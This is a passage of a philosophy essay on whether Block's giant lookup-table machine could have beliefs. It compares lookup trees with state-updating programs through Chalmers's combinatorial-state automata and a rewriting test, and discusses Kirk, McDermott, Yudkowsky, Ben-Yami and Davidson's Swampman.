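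A state-updating program can do this with ten memory cells, one for each matter. Nine entries govern each cell, as in the original program, so the whole program has 90 entries. If we describe the same program by its total states, its machine table has 59,049 × 30 = 1,771,470 entries. This table correctly predicts everything the program does, but it makes it hard to see that a report about the bakery does not affect the rain cell and that the answer to "umbrella?" depends on the rain cell alone.

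These cells exist together and each has its own effects, but they do not yet interact. Suppose one cell records whether it is raining, another whether rain would stop the match, and a third whether the match is off. We can make them interact by adding a thirty-first input, "so?". When the program receives this input, it sets the third cell to "yes" if the first two both contain "yes", and otherwise leaves it alone. If we reset either of the first two cells by hand before someone types "so?", the third will not change. Two states of the program now jointly cause another, roughly as the belief that it is raining and the belief that rain would stop the match might cause someone to conclude that the match is off.

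### Combinatorial-state automata

Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993, gives a formal account of machines like this. A combinatorial-state automaton is an automaton whose state is a list of values, [s₁, s₂, …, sₙ], instead of a single label. Each part of the list has its own rule, which fixes its next value from the present values of all the parts and the input:

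s′ⱼ = fⱼ(s₁, s₂, …, sₙ, input)

The outputs have similar rules. In practice, most parts depend on only a few others. In the example, the next value of the cell for the match depends on its current value, the input and two other cells.

A physical system implements such an automaton if we can pair each part of the list with a different region of the system, and the regions would affect one another as the rules require. This must hold for every combination of values, including those that never occur. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so a system that implements it must satisfy at least that many conditions. Chalmers thinks very few physical systems would satisfy them.

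The lookup tree does not implement the ten-cell program in this sense. That would require ten regions that could each change while the others stayed the same, but the tree has only one marker. An engineer can reset the program's rain cell without touching the other nine. To get the same effect in the tree, she would have to move the marker to a node with different replies about rain but the same replies about everything else, which would replace the one state on which all of the machine's answers depend. The tree can still implement an automaton with a single part.

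Chalmers mentions lookup tables in this paper only in passing, while explaining why he does not want to defend the possibility of machine minds by appealing to the Turing test. He says that systems with no mentality at all might produce any given kind of behaviour, and gives Block's giant tables as an example. He relies instead on causal topology, his term for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever they are made of. Replacing neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job would preserve this pattern. He follows Armstrong and Lewis in holding that a causal role defines a state such as belief, so a system with the same pattern would share our beliefs as far as these depend on what is inside us.

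Chalmers's argument about neurons and chips is meant to show that the right organisation is sufficient for having a mind. The case against the lookup tree needs a different claim, that some such organisation is necessary. Someone could accept Chalmers's argument and still think that a tree has beliefs by some other means. To rule this out, functionalists have to appeal to their definition of belief and show that the role of belief in everyday psychology requires separate, interacting parts.

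Miłkowski (2011) argues that Chalmers is wrong to specify all computations as combinatorial-state automata, because this makes his account of computation too narrow for explanation in the behavioural sciences. If so, functionalists can still use these automata to state the requirement precisely, but they should not assume that every mind must fit this form.

### Robots that run from a table

In *Sentience, Causation and Some Robots* (1986) and in later books, Robert Kirk discussed a robot that contains a machine table for a person's total states and follows it step by step. The robot behaves as the person would, but Kirk denied that it would be sentient, because its states do not interact as a person's do.

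Kirk's robot differs from a lookup tree because it can return to earlier states and reuse the same entries. A version for the ten matters would have a pointer with 59,049 positions and could talk forever. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson therefore could not object that its states are nodes it uses only once, but the requirement of many interacting states still applies to it.

The rewriting test shows how these machines differ. Suppose we want each to answer "umbrella?" with "no" instead of "yes" whenever the last weather report was of rain. The tree in this table covers eleven turns, enough for a report on each matter and one question.

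| Machine | What changes during a conversation | Number of entries | Entries we must rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-cell program | Ten memory cells | 90 | 1 |
| Table-driven robot | One pointer | 1,771,470 | 19,683 |
| Lookup tree | One marker | About 18,000 trillion | About 152 trillion |

The robot needs 19,683 changes because the other nine matters can combine in 3⁹ ways while it is raining. Its table has a separate reply about the umbrella for each combination, although the bakery and the train have nothing to do with the umbrella.

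Block had used a similar robot against functionalism. He first imagined a robot controlled by an army of people, each doing the job of one square in a machine table. William Lycan objected that we doubt that the robot has a mind only because we look too closely at its parts. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say much the same about the China Brain. In *Are Absent Qualia Impossible?* (1980), Block therefore replaced the army with a single operator, so that there is no crowd to distract us from the robot as a whole. The operator has the table on the wall of his compartment. As Block later summarised the case, the operator's attention to one column of the table plays exactly the causal role of the corresponding state.

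The operator's attention, however, can only play the role of a total state. Suppose column 17 is for someone who believes it is raining, wants coffee and has a sore foot. When the operator attends to column 17, his attention has the combined effects of all three states, and nothing in the compartment has the effects of the sore foot alone. A functionalist who follows Lewis can therefore say that the robot lacks the states that everyday psychology describes. But Block and Fodor mention that each state in a machine table might correspond to a conjunction of mental states. If it can, the operator's attention to column 17 might be the belief, the desire and the soreness all at once.

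Block himself calls another robot unintelligent because of how its states are related. This robot contains a small person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual, in Chinese, that describes your psychology. When someone asks the robot who its favourite philosopher is, the small person works out that you would make the sound "Heraclitus" and has the robot make it. In a note, Block asserts without argument that some robots whose operators manipulate symbols are intelligent. But he says we can justifiably call this one unintelligent because the causal relations among its states "do not mirror the causal relations among our mental states".

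Functionalists can welcome this explanation, since it uses only what their theory already says about mental states. If it is a good reason to deny that the robot with the manual is intelligent, it should also be a good reason to deny that the lookup tree is. However, it is not obvious that the robot's states fail to mirror ours. Chalmers argues that when the man in Searle's Chinese room simulates a brain with a symbol for each neuron, the slips of paper that carry the symbols affect one another as the neurons would. The small person's notes might do the same if he kept one for each of your beliefs and desires and revised each in light of the others, but not if he only kept his place in a table of total states.

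### Building the parts into a lookup table

The requirement would be too weak if a slight redesign of the lookup table could satisfy it. The easiest redesign changes only how we describe the machine. We can group the tree's nodes by the last report about rain, group them again by the last report about the bakery, and so on for all ten matters, so that each node belongs to ten groups. If the marker is in the "raining" and "bakery open" groups, a report that the bakery has closed moves it to a node in the "raining" and "bakery closed" groups. Until the tree runs out, the marker's moves between groups match the program's rules exactly.

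Chalmers requires each part of an automaton to have its own physical region. Without some such condition, he shows, any system that implements the automaton's total states would also implement its parts, so requiring the extra structure would add nothing. But he admits that separate regions may be too strict a requirement. A computer with virtual memory may store the same value in different places at different times and keep a pointer to its current location, and we would not want to say that the machine had lost a belief just because its memory had moved.

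To allow for such machines, he suggests that a system might implement one automaton directly and another indirectly, through a suitable mathematical relation between the two. The lookup tree is also mathematically related to the ten-cell program, since each node corresponds to one combination of the cells' values. A functionalist who relaxes the condition for virtual memory therefore has to explain why the relation is suitable there but not in the lookup tree.

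A machine with several markers would have separate regions. Suppose we build ten trees, one for each matter, each with 13 nodes and its own marker, like the original weather tree. An input about the bakery moves only the marker in the bakery's tree. Together the trees have 130 nodes and can handle three inputs on each matter. Each marker can move while the others stay still, so until the trees run out, this machine meets the condition that the tree with one marker failed. Each of its parts is still a lookup table, so the need for many states at once is not much of an obstacle to building a mind from lookup tables.

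The ten trees cannot handle "so?", because the marker for the match would have to move according to the positions of two other markers. Chalmers describes a similar problem for a machine whose parts each keep their own record of the inputs. The parts cannot affect one another, so the machine fails as soon as one part's next value depends on the others. He then considers copying every part's record, along with the new input, into every part at each step. With three parts, the records roughly triple in length at each step. After 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times their original length, and the machine soon becomes larger than the known universe.

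Chalmers is reassured by this explosion, which he takes to show that no physically possible system is a false implementation of this kind. A functionalist who is answering Block should not be reassured, because Block's own example is also merely possible. Chalmers accepts that the possibility of such systems is troubling, and thinks a better account of implementation would exclude them.

A designer can also build interaction into a lookup table without copying records. The machine has to store the marker's position somehow, and could do so as an address of several digits. Suppose the first ten digits give the values of the program's ten cells, each digit has its own place in the chip, and a further number identifies the conversation so far. If the marker is at a node whose digits indicate that it is raining and that rain would stop the match, and someone types "so?", the link leads to an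 address whose digit for the match indicates that it is off.

If an engineer changed only the digit for rain, the machine might look for an address that did not exist. The makers can prevent this by adding a node for every combination of the ten digits with every conversation number. That makes the table up to 59,049 times larger than the original tree, but a machine that need only be possible can be any size. To fill in the table, the makers would need to know how the program's cells work as well as what replies it gives. Changing either of the two relevant digits by hand would then change the effect of "so?" on the digit for the match. Apart from the limit on conversation length, this machine satisfies the conditions for implementing the ten-cell program, including the interaction, although it still looks up every reply.

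Few people who think Block's machine has no mind will change their verdict on learning that its makers numbered the nodes this way. So if the verdict is right, the machine must lack something besides many interacting states. Functionalists could add Chalmers's condition that each transition have a uniform mechanism. The redesigned table fails this condition because a separate link produces the conclusion about the match in every conversation, whereas the program always uses the same rule. But functionalists would then be excluding the table because its rules are not general, and we already knew from the rewriting test that the same is true of the tree with a single marker.

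### How closely the parts must match ours

The requirement also risks excluding too much. If a thinker's parts had to interact exactly as the neurons in a human brain do, Block's Martians would have no thoughts, and some humans might not either. Chalmers says the relevant organisation of the brain is probably at the level of neurons or above, and he allows that people may differ significantly in it. This is not a problem for him because he is looking for a sufficient condition for having a mind. Matching a brain neuron by neuron is a safe way to reproduce its beliefs, whether or not a coarser match would also work.

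Block and Fodor give an example of what goes wrong when a theory demands too close a match between mental states. Suppose you are most likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe, and someone else is most likely to say "darn". That difference alone can make two machine-table states distinct, so if pains were such states, you and the other person would never have the same kind of pain. Differences also spread backwards through the table, because two states that lead to different next states are themselves different. A small difference between two people could therefore leave them with few or no mental states in common.

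Block and Fodor conclude that psychological laws should determine which states count as the same, just as physical laws make a particle's charge, but not its distance from the North Pole, relevant to what kind of particle it is. Common-sense functionalists can similarly say that everyday psychology determines which states count as the same. A Martian who translates every English sentence into logical notation before reasoning with it can still have separate beliefs about rain and the match and draw a conclusion from both. The Martian therefore meets the requirement at the level of everyday psychology, whatever happens at lower levels.

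A defender of the lookup tree may complain that even this is chauvinist. Block considers a related objection, that a system with very different processing may lack "intelligence" but have something just as good, which it could call "shmintelligence". He replies that he objects to his machine because it lacks richness, not merely because it differs from us. Functionalists who require interacting states can say more exactly what the machine lacks, but they still have to explain why storing several beliefs in a single state would be worse than a Martian's unusual way of reasoning.

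### Whether one state can be many beliefs

People cannot have a separate memory cell for every belief they are capable of having. Block and Fodor point out that, apart from limits of memory and lifespan, someone could believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, that 3 + 3 = 6, and so on without end. Nobody could list all of these beliefs in a machine table. A list would also leave out the structure of beliefs, such as the fact that the belief that P is somehow part of the belief that P and Q. Block and Fodor compare beliefs to sentences, which we construct from a stock of words by applying rules repeatedly.

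Block and Fodor suggest that mental states are more like what they call computational states, which include any state we can specify in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and machine-table states, such as having just proved a certain theorem. This category is broad enough to include the state of having the marker on one of the weather tree's five rain nodes. If any sort of computational state can be a belief, the tree can have many beliefs at once with a single marker. Their point about structure would still count against the tree, because nothing in it builds the state for "P and Q" out of the state for P.

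A debate about neural networks bears on this reply. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that everyday psychology treats beliefs as separate states with separate effects. In their example, Alice has two reasons to go to her office. She wants to send some e-mail and to speak to her research assistant, who she believes is there. Either reason would have been enough, but we normally suppose that she might have gone for only one of them.

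Ramsey, Stich and Garon compared this with a small network they had trained to classify each of sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false. The network stored what it had learned in the strengths of its connections, and each connection contributed to many of its outputs. No part of the network stored only the belief that dogs have fur, so it made no sense to ask whether that belief had been active in producing a particular output while another was idle. They concluded that if models like this describe human memory correctly, people do not have beliefs as everyday psychology understands them.

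We can apply their test to the weather machines. Suppose the machine should now answer "umbrella?" with "yes" if it is raining or a friend has asked to borrow the umbrella. A program might check its rain cell first and check the cell for the friend only if it is not raining. When both reasons are present, the rain cell produces the answer and the program never reads the other cell. In the tree, the marker is on a node labelled "yes", and it got there because of both reports. If either report had been negative, the marker would have been on a different node, also labelled "yes". Nothing that happens when the machine reads the node makes the answer depend on the rain instead of the friend.

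This gives functionalists a much better reason to care about separate parts than the number of cells does. Everyday psychology distinguishes the reason someone acted on from a reason she merely had, and this distinction seems impossible to draw for a creature whose beliefs are all one state. This argument also doesn't depend on any feeling that lookup tables are stupid. But it applies to the neural network as well, even though a network has many interacting parts. Chalmers notes that in such systems a pattern of activity across many simple units usually carries the meaning, and a single unit may have none. A network can therefore be a combinatorial-state automaton with thousands of parts without having a part for each belief.

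Functionalists could hold that neither the network nor the tree has beliefs. They would then have to accept that discoveries about how the brain stores information might show that people have never believed anything. Many philosophers would sooner give up the idea that beliefs must be separate. If they give it up, they can no longer object to the tree on the ground that one state has to serve as all its beliefs.

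## Whether the table's author can supply the missing dependence

The rewriting test showed that changing the replies at one node of the tree leaves the replies at later nodes as they were. But the replies at different nodes are still related. In the weather tree, R and RU both have "yes" beside "umbrella?" because whoever filled in the tree knew that asking about an umbrella doesn't change the weather, and made the second answer agree with the first. Perhaps the dependence that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson could not find in the machine is in its author.

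### One author, two entries

Suppose the author decides, before writing anything, that the machine should answer "yes" whenever the last report was of rain. This decision causes both entries:

- the author's decision → "yes" at R
- the author's decision → "yes" at RU

Neither entry causes the other. The author caused both, as a drop in air pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm. Rewriting R leaves RU unchanged, just as pushing the barometer's needle down by hand doesn't cause a storm. To change both entries, we would have had to change the author's mind before the entries were written.

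It may be true that if R had said "no", the author must have been thinking differently, and so RU would have said "no" as well. But this doesn't show that R causes RU, because we infer it by going back from an effect to its cause and then forward to another effect. The same reasoning would imply that barometers cause storms, which is why Lewis's theory of causation excludes such "backtracking".

Block describes programmers who fill in the tree row by row, and a careful one might look back at R before choosing the reply for RU. The reply at R would then help to cause the reply at RU, through the programmer. But this would happen once, while the tree was being made. By the time the marker reaches R, the reply there no longer influences the reply at RU.

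Functionalism seems to require the dependence to occur while the machine runs, because a belief is defined partly by its effects in whoever has it. If the table's author concluded last year that rain would mean taking an umbrella, the author's beliefs played the right roles then, and that is evidence of the author's mind.

Earlier thinking can sometimes make a later act intelligent, however. A woman may decide at breakfast to take her umbrella if it rains, and then pick it up at noon without further thought. Her act at noon is intelligent because of what she thought at breakfast, when in a small way she wrote a table for herself. But she also notices at noon that it is raining, and the weather tree's author never does. He only considered what the machine should say if someone reported rain. When the report comes, only the marker's position registers it. So even if the author supplies all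 the reasoning, he cannot supply the belief that it is raining.

### Radios, actors and echoes

Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. A radio with an intelligent person at the other end gives sensible replies, but the capacity to produce them belongs to the person. Block thinks the lookup-table machine is also a conduit for other people's intelligence. Unlike the radio, though, the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly by itself, because the people who thought up the replies receive nothing the interrogator types and influence the conversation only through what they stored beforehand.

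In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), the computer scientist Drew McDermott doubts that it matters whether people give the replies live or record them beforehand. He begins with an actor who plays Aunt Bertha live over a text link. Nobody would credit the equipment with the actor's replies. He then estimates that, even with limits on length and vocabulary, a judge could type about 10³⁶⁷ different remarks at each turn. At the next stage, that many actors each record a reply to one possible remark, and the judge receives the reply to the remark he types. After that, about 10⁷³⁴ actors record replies two turns ahead, and so on, until the actors have recorded the whole tree of replies before the conversation starts. Only the delay between recording a reply and delivering it has increased, and McDermott sees "no credible boundary" between a delay that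 is short enough and one that is too long. He quotes Richard Purtill, who argued in 1971 that answers a programmer writes out and stores are just as human in origin as those the human contestant types.

At every stage except the last, the actors keep working after the judge has begun, and his remarks determine which branches they extend. At the last stage, they hear nothing from him. This difference, which Block pointed out, doesn't depend on the length of the delay. It affects whether the judge is communicating with the actors, since at the last stage they never find out if he mentions that it is raining. But the table has no better claim to the thinking behind its replies at the last stage than at the earlier ones. McDermott concludes that a table made this way should not be allowed to enter the Turing test, but not that every lookup table is mindless, because he thinks a mindless procedure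 could derive one from an intelligent program.

Block denies that his point about programmers applies to every machine that people design. Someone who built an intelligent machine would presumably give it general ways of learning and solving problems, and the intelligence it then exhibited would be its own, just as our intelligence is our own even if our parents did most of the work of producing it. But if the lookup-table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that particular conversation, and his colleagues may praise him for his cleverness.

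Block also tells a chess story that the philosopher Georges Rey assured him was true. A man plays two grandmasters at once, taking black against the first and white against the second. He plays the first grandmaster's opening move against the second, plays the second's reply against the first, and carries on in this way. The man's brilliant moves are no evidence of his own intelligence because they merely reflect his opponents' intelligence, and Block says the same of his machine.

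But the man in the story does have a mind, and so does the person in the case where a scientist interferes with someone's brain using a probe. Knowing who is responsible for a clever reply tells us who deserves credit for it, but not whether the thing that delivered it has any thoughts. Block says only that echoes "provide no reason" to attribute intelligence to the machine, so he needs a further argument to show that it has none.

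### Tables that nobody wrote

Block says in a note that his machine is unintelligent because its responses are *mere* echoes, by which he means that its information processing is "of the most elementary sort". If a cosmic accident had produced the same machine, its replies would not echo anyone, but it would be just as unintelligent. He adds elsewhere that the stored strings might keep growing longer without programmers, so the capacity to talk forever would not be sufficient for intelligence either.

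The verdict stays the same when the author is gone, which undermines any explanation that rests on authorship and counts against the idea that an author could supply the missing dependence. In an accidental weather tree, the "yes" at R and the "yes" at RU agree by luck, without even a common cause. Yet it runs step by step exactly as the written tree does, and it is hard to believe that one of them thinks and the other does not. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's objection is unaffected, since it depends on the later nodes already existing and not on how they came to exist.

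Such an accident would be extremely unlikely. The weather tree has 39 replies, and each is one of four: "noted", "yes", "no" or "I don't know". If the links are correct and each reply is equally likely to be any of the four, the chance of getting them all right is one in 4³⁹, or about one in 3 × 10²³. The chance would be far smaller for a table that could hold a real conversation, and almost all accidental tables would print gibberish. McDermott points out that if we allow such accidents, we must also allow a table that happens to settle every mathematical conjecture people care about, and another that composes symphonies like Mozart's.

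In *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay about consciousness, Yudkowsky (2008) argues that we should not simply stipulate that such a giant lookup table (a "GLUT") exists. Even a table for conversations of twenty remarks, each ten words long and drawn from a vocabulary of 850 words, would need 7.6 × 10⁵⁸⁵ entries. If someone tells us that such a table talks about consciousness just as a person would, he asks where the table came from.

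The obvious explanation for the table is that someone computed it from a detailed description of a human brain. In that case, Yudkowsky says, the table is like a mobile phone, which produces talk about consciousness because a conscious person is at the other end. The computation would have had to work through every possible series of inputs. He thinks it would have created vast numbers of people, most of whom would have gone mad because what they sensed bore no relation to what they did.

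A philosopher might reply that a random process produced the table. Yudkowsky then asks how anyone found it among all the tables that print nonsense. He argues that whatever picked it was probably conscious, so the table still relays a conscious mind's talk, as a phone does, but with one more step in between. If the philosopher insists that someone picked it by pure chance, Yudkowsky traces the table's sensible talk to the philosopher who specified the example, and to our own brains, which fill in what the table would say.

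This is a good explanation of why a lookup table would talk sense, and a useful warning that when we imagine the machine's witty replies in a thought experiment, we are the ones thinking them up. However, it doesn't settle whether the table has a mind. The phone comparison assumes that the table adds nothing to what its source put in, which Pelczar would dispute. Yudkowsky eventually considers a table that someone drew by pure chance. He thinks it would not be conscious, because if consciousness were only a matter of inputs and outputs, even a lookup table would be conscious. But an input-output functionalist can accept that result.

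So Yudkowsky's verdict, like Block's, does not depend on where the table came from. A functionalist character in Yudkowsky's essay gives a more promising reason for it, based on what happens inside the machine. The character objects that the table has "the wrong pattern of levers". For example, it contains nothing that forms beliefs about its own beliefs.

### Whether the fault is in the machine's behaviour

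Hanoch Ben-Yami thinks we can assess the machine's intelligence without looking inside it. In *Behaviorism and psychologism* (2005), he agrees with Block that it lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. He summarises the argument in an interview with Marshall, *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*. We know that the machine is unintelligent, he says, because it can only reproduce answers that someone gave it in advance. If its programmers had given it unintelligent answers, it would have answered unintelligently. The judge in a Turing test is fooled because he does not know this about the machine's linguistic capacities.

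If Ben-Yami is right, Block's example supports a form of behaviourism that requires only that whatever determines what someone thinks be public or capable of being made public. This differs from Ryle's behaviourism because Ben-Yami rejects attempts to define thoughts as dispositions to behave. He agrees with Wittgenstein that, for the purposes of psychology, there may be chaos inside.

The finished machine would respond sensibly to anything anyone could say to it. It would answer unintelligently only if we replaced its stored replies, and no remark from an interrogator would do that. Jones would also answer unintelligently if we rearranged his brain thoroughly enough. The weather program is no better off than the tree, since it also outputs whatever someone has written in its wet row.

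Ben-Yami could reply that we ordinarily give people answers by telling them what to say, and that an intelligent person will notice if the answers are silly. That is true, but if the interrogator tells the machine what to say, it will react as the person it copies would, and only someone who can write to its memory can make it recite nonsense.

The accidental table is even harder for this argument to handle, because nobody gave it any answers. Ben-Yami would have to say that the table can only reproduce answers it already contains. But that describes how the machine works inside, so Ben-Yami would be conceding Block's point.

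### Swampman and the mnemonist

A table's origin does not seem to settle whether it thinks, although many philosophers hold that a thinker must have the right kind of past. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson say that the rationality of a belief depends partly on how it developed. The best-known test of whether a thinker needs the right kind of past is in Davidson's essay *Knowing One's Own Mind*. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and destroys Davidson, who is standing nearby. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into an exact physical replica of him. The replica, Swampman, moves into Davidson's house and seems to write philosophy articles, and no one can tell him from Davidson.

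Davidson still thought there was a difference. In a passage that Millikan (2014) quotes in *On Swampkinds*, he says that Swampman cannot recognise Davidson's friends because it "never cognized anything in the first place". He also could not see how Swampman could mean anything by the sounds it makes or have any thoughts. Other philosophers, whom *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* calls "Swampman intuitionists", think that Swampman, like Davidson, would have states with content.

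Both reactions are partly right. Swampman cannot recognise or remember people it has never met, because both words imply an earlier meeting. But most of the roles functionalists describe concern what tends to happen. A pain that begins with a stray nerve signal instead of an injury is still a pain. If someone tells Swampman that it is raining and that rain will stop the match, it will conclude that the match is off. Within a minute of the lightning strike, its later states depend on its earlier ones much as ours do. The same is true of Frankenstein's newly made person and of the five-minute-old person in Ludwig's example.

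Neither Swampman nor an accidental lookup tree for Davidson's life has an author or has ever learned anything. If Swampman thinks and the tree does not, their pasts cannot explain the difference, because those pasts are the same in the relevant respects. If Davidson is right and neither thinks, the accidental tree lacks thoughts for a reason unrelated to lookup tables. A tree that people had written might then have a better claim to thought than Swampman, since its words would at least come from people who had used them to talk about real umbrellas. Either way, the lack of a suitable past does not explain what is wrong with looking up replies.

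Some philosophers would base the requirement on why a structure persists. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* defends the principle that content depends on structures that get a function from the causal reason for their continued presence. A creature formed by accident might later meet such a requirement if some of its structures persisted because of what they did. A node of the lookup tree could not, because the machine uses it at most once, and it stays on the chip afterwards whether or not its reply was helpful. The weather program uses its rows repeatedly, but they also stay in place regardless of the results. So this principle does not favour the program over the tree.

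Another of Block's examples shows that the right sort of past is not sufficient either. Block imagines someone with little understanding but an extraordinary memory, like that of a man the psychologist Alexander Luria studied. A team of brilliant philosophers gives him conversations to learn by heart, and he can then carry on a brilliant philosophical conversation. Similarly, someone who knows only English could memorise replies in Chinese.

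Unlike the tree, the mnemonist learned his replies through his own experience, but he still does not understand them. So learning through experience does not seem to be enough to explain why an adult can know a multiplication table by heart while the tree knows nothing.

Block grants in a note that the mnemonist has a mind, since someone who wants to appear clever and thinks that memorising strings will help already has thought or reason to some degree. The mnemonist's own thoughts develop normally, but the conversation he recites does not express them. His behaviour may reveal this. If someone tells the English speaker in Chinese that the building is on fire, he may reply sensibly and stay in his chair. Jones's Blockhead twin would leave the building, because its tree covers everything Jones would do. The mnemonist therefore shows that stored replies need not come from understanding, but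 the ways we can detect his lack of understanding would not work with the tree.

### The right past and the right future

Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's first step could express either of two requirements, which these cases separate. On a backward-looking reading, a state is a thought only if earlier states and experiences produced it in the right way. On a forward-looking reading, it is a thought only if it is disposed to produce the right later states, given whatever happens next. When Swampman first appears, it fails the backward-looking requirement but meets the forward-looking one.

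Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson's remarks about believing that the Earth is round suggest the backward-looking reading. But their comparison with Frankenstein fits the forward-looking reading, since they do not suggest that lacking a childhood would prevent the person he makes on Monday from thinking that day.

The forward-looking reading is better for functionalists, since it counts Swampman as a thinker and still lets them look for a fault in the tree. Whether the tree has this fault depends on how much of it we consider. The whole machine is disposed to continue correctly until the tree ends, but the active node contributes only a link to the next node.

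Leaving the replies to chance again shows how little this is. An accident that got all 12 replies in the first two rows of the weather tree right would not help with the third row, which needs another 27 lucky results, or the fourth, which needs 81 more. If the program's instructions for setting the memory cell are correct, the chance of getting all nine of its replies right is one in 4⁹, or 262,144. After that, the program would answer correctly for any number of turns. Swampman is like the program, because one stroke of lightning would be enough for the rest of its life. A tree for Davidson's life would need new luck at every row.

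If someone removed the third row of the weather tree before a conversation began, the machine would still answer the first two remarks perfectly and then produce no more replies. A defender of the tree may say that the later rows are simply parts of the machine, and that a person who lost part of his brain on Monday might not manage on Tuesday either. But the parts of the brain he needs on Tuesday are largely the ones he was already using on Monday.

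## Whether the difference is one of kind or of degree

A machine can use a part once, a few times or constantly, so many possible machines lie between a lookup tree and a state-updating program. If small steps lead from one to the other, the objection to the tree may rest on only a difference of degree. Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson claim a difference of kind, saying that the tree's early states play "the wrong kind of role" in causing its later ones.

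### Shrinking the umbrella tree

Suppose the weather tree covers 20 turns instead of three. It then has 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁹ nodes, or (3²⁰ − 1)/2 = 1,743,392,200. Many of these nodes have the same future, meaning the machine would answer any series of further inputs the same way from each of them. RR and DR have the same future, for example, because only the latest weather report affects what the machine will say. We can delete DR and send the marker to RR instead.

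If we merge all the nodes that have the same future, 58 remain, one for the first turn and three (blank, wet and dry) for each of the other 19. Nodes for different turns stay separate because the machine has a different number of turns left at each. If we drop the limit on turns, the 58 nodes merge into the three rows of the state-updating program.

The next table gives the results of the rewriting test for all three machines. The last column covers a conversation that begins with a report of rain and continues with 19 repetitions of "umbrella?". Just after the report, we take the "yes" that the machine is about to use and change it to "no".

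| Machine | Nodes or rows | Stored replies we must change so that it never says "yes" | Answers that change in this conversation if we change one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tree | 1,743,392,200 | 871,696,090 | 1 |
| Merged tree | 58 | 19 | 1 |
| Program with no turn limit | 3 | 1 | 19 |

Merging makes the tree about 30 million times smaller and lets one stored reply be used in many possible conversations. The "yes" for the last turn covers 581,130,733 different series of earlier inputs. But only one of those series can occur in any one conversation, and the machine still uses each node at most once. The merged tree would fit on a sheet of paper, but it does no better on the rewriting test than the original tree of over a billion nodes.

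Only dropping the turn limit lets one row determine several replies in the same conversation, and even this change can be gradual. An engineer could give the machine 20 copies of the program's three rows, one for each turn. Or she could give it ten copies that each cover two turns, or a single copy that covers all 20. Changing one "yes" would then affect at most one, two or 19 answers, respectively.

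Merging also loses information, because the marker's position no longer records the whole conversation. If a mind only needed its later states to depend as much as possible on its earlier ones, the full tree would be the best of the three machines.

### From stored sums to general rules

A machine that deals with several subjects can also reuse entries across them. The program for ten independent facts needed 90 entries, nine for each fact, because its rule about rain applied regardless of what the bakery was doing. The ten sets of nine entries have the same form, so we could replace them with a single set and have the program record which fact each input concerns. Changing "yes" to "certainly" in that set would change the machine's answers on all ten subjects.

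Weather reports are too simple for the remaining steps, so suppose the machine must also add pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 999. A table that stores every sum has a million entries, and changing one entry changes the answer to only one question.

Another machine begins with an empty table and a procedure for adding. The first time someone asks for 347 + 702, it works out 1,049 and stores the result. After that it looks the answer up. If a fault causes an error in the first calculation, the machine will repeat the wrong answer whenever someone asks the question again. So an earlier event in the machine has determined what a later entry contains, which is what Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson find missing in the lookup tree. Their complaint cannot be about lookup as such, because this machine too may spend most of its time looking things up.

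A third machine calculates every sum afresh, column by column, from a table of a hundred one-digit sums and a rule for carrying. If we change its entry for 7 + 2 from 9 to 8, it will give 1,048 for 347 + 702. In total, it will get 29,701 of the million sums wrong, which are all those with a 7 in some column of the first number and a 2 in the same column of the second. The machine could add much longer numbers without any new entries.

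The last machine can revise its rules. If someone tells it to round every answer to the nearest ten from now on, that one remark changes 900,000 of its million answers, because the other 100,000 already end in zero. A lookup tree could contain conversations with this remark, but its makers would have to write in the rounded answers one by one after every occurrence of it.

These figures (one, 29,701 and 900,000) don't belong on a single scale, because the first two count what happens when an engineer alters the machine and the third counts what happens when someone talks to it. A calculator would score well on the engineer's test even if it couldn't remember anything. The machine that stores its results remembers a good deal, though each stored result affects only one question. As we saw, an engineer can also replace a rule that changes with a memory cell that selects between fixed rules,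 so the final step marks a less sharp difference than it seems to.

### Turning a mind's program into a table

The series can also run the other way, as when McDermott begins with a program that models Aunt Bertha and converts it into a lookup table. He assumes for the sake of argument that such a program could have her beliefs and desires, and leaves aside whether it would have conscious experiences. Anyone who rejects this assumption thinks that no program could have a mind, and so does not need a separate argument about lookup tables.

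The program runs in a loop. At each turn it reads a remark, works out a reply from its knowledge base, prints the reply, updates the knowledge base and begins again. The knowledge base is a store of facts, such as that Bertha's husband is called Herb. In outline, McDermott's conversion has five steps:

1. Add a clock that tracks how much of the hour is left.
2. Unroll the loop, which means replacing the instruction to begin again with a fresh copy of all the instructions for the next turn.
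3. Split each copy into branches, one for each remark that the judge might type.
4. In each branch, the remark and the contents of the knowledge base are now fixed, so do all the calculations in advance and put the finished reply in their place.
5. Rearrange the branches into one long list, where each entry pairs the judge's remarks so far with a reply.

Compilers, the programs that prepare other programs to run, often unroll short loops to make them faster. McDermott's version of unrolling is absurdly wasteful, but he points out that people who believe in the lookup table already assume that storage is no constraint.

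At the end of the process, the knowledge base is gone, and the name "Herb" just occurs in a vast number of replies. McDermott asks when the program stopped being intelligent, and finds "no plausible point" at which it could have lost its mental states. He concludes that Braddon-Mitchell and Jackson went too far. On his view, the role of the state that governs the table's early replies differs in detail, but not in kind, from that of the corresponding state in Bertha's program. The table might be an optimised version of a short-lived mind, and we can't dismiss the idea that it thinks.

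His second argument concerns the shape of the tree. A computer that runs for an hour passes through a limited number of total states. If it models a person, it will almost certainly never repeat a total state, because it will remember more at the end than at the beginning. Its possible histories therefore form a tree too. A diagram of this tree shows which state follows which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next. A chip might do it by carrying out all of Bertha's reasoning.

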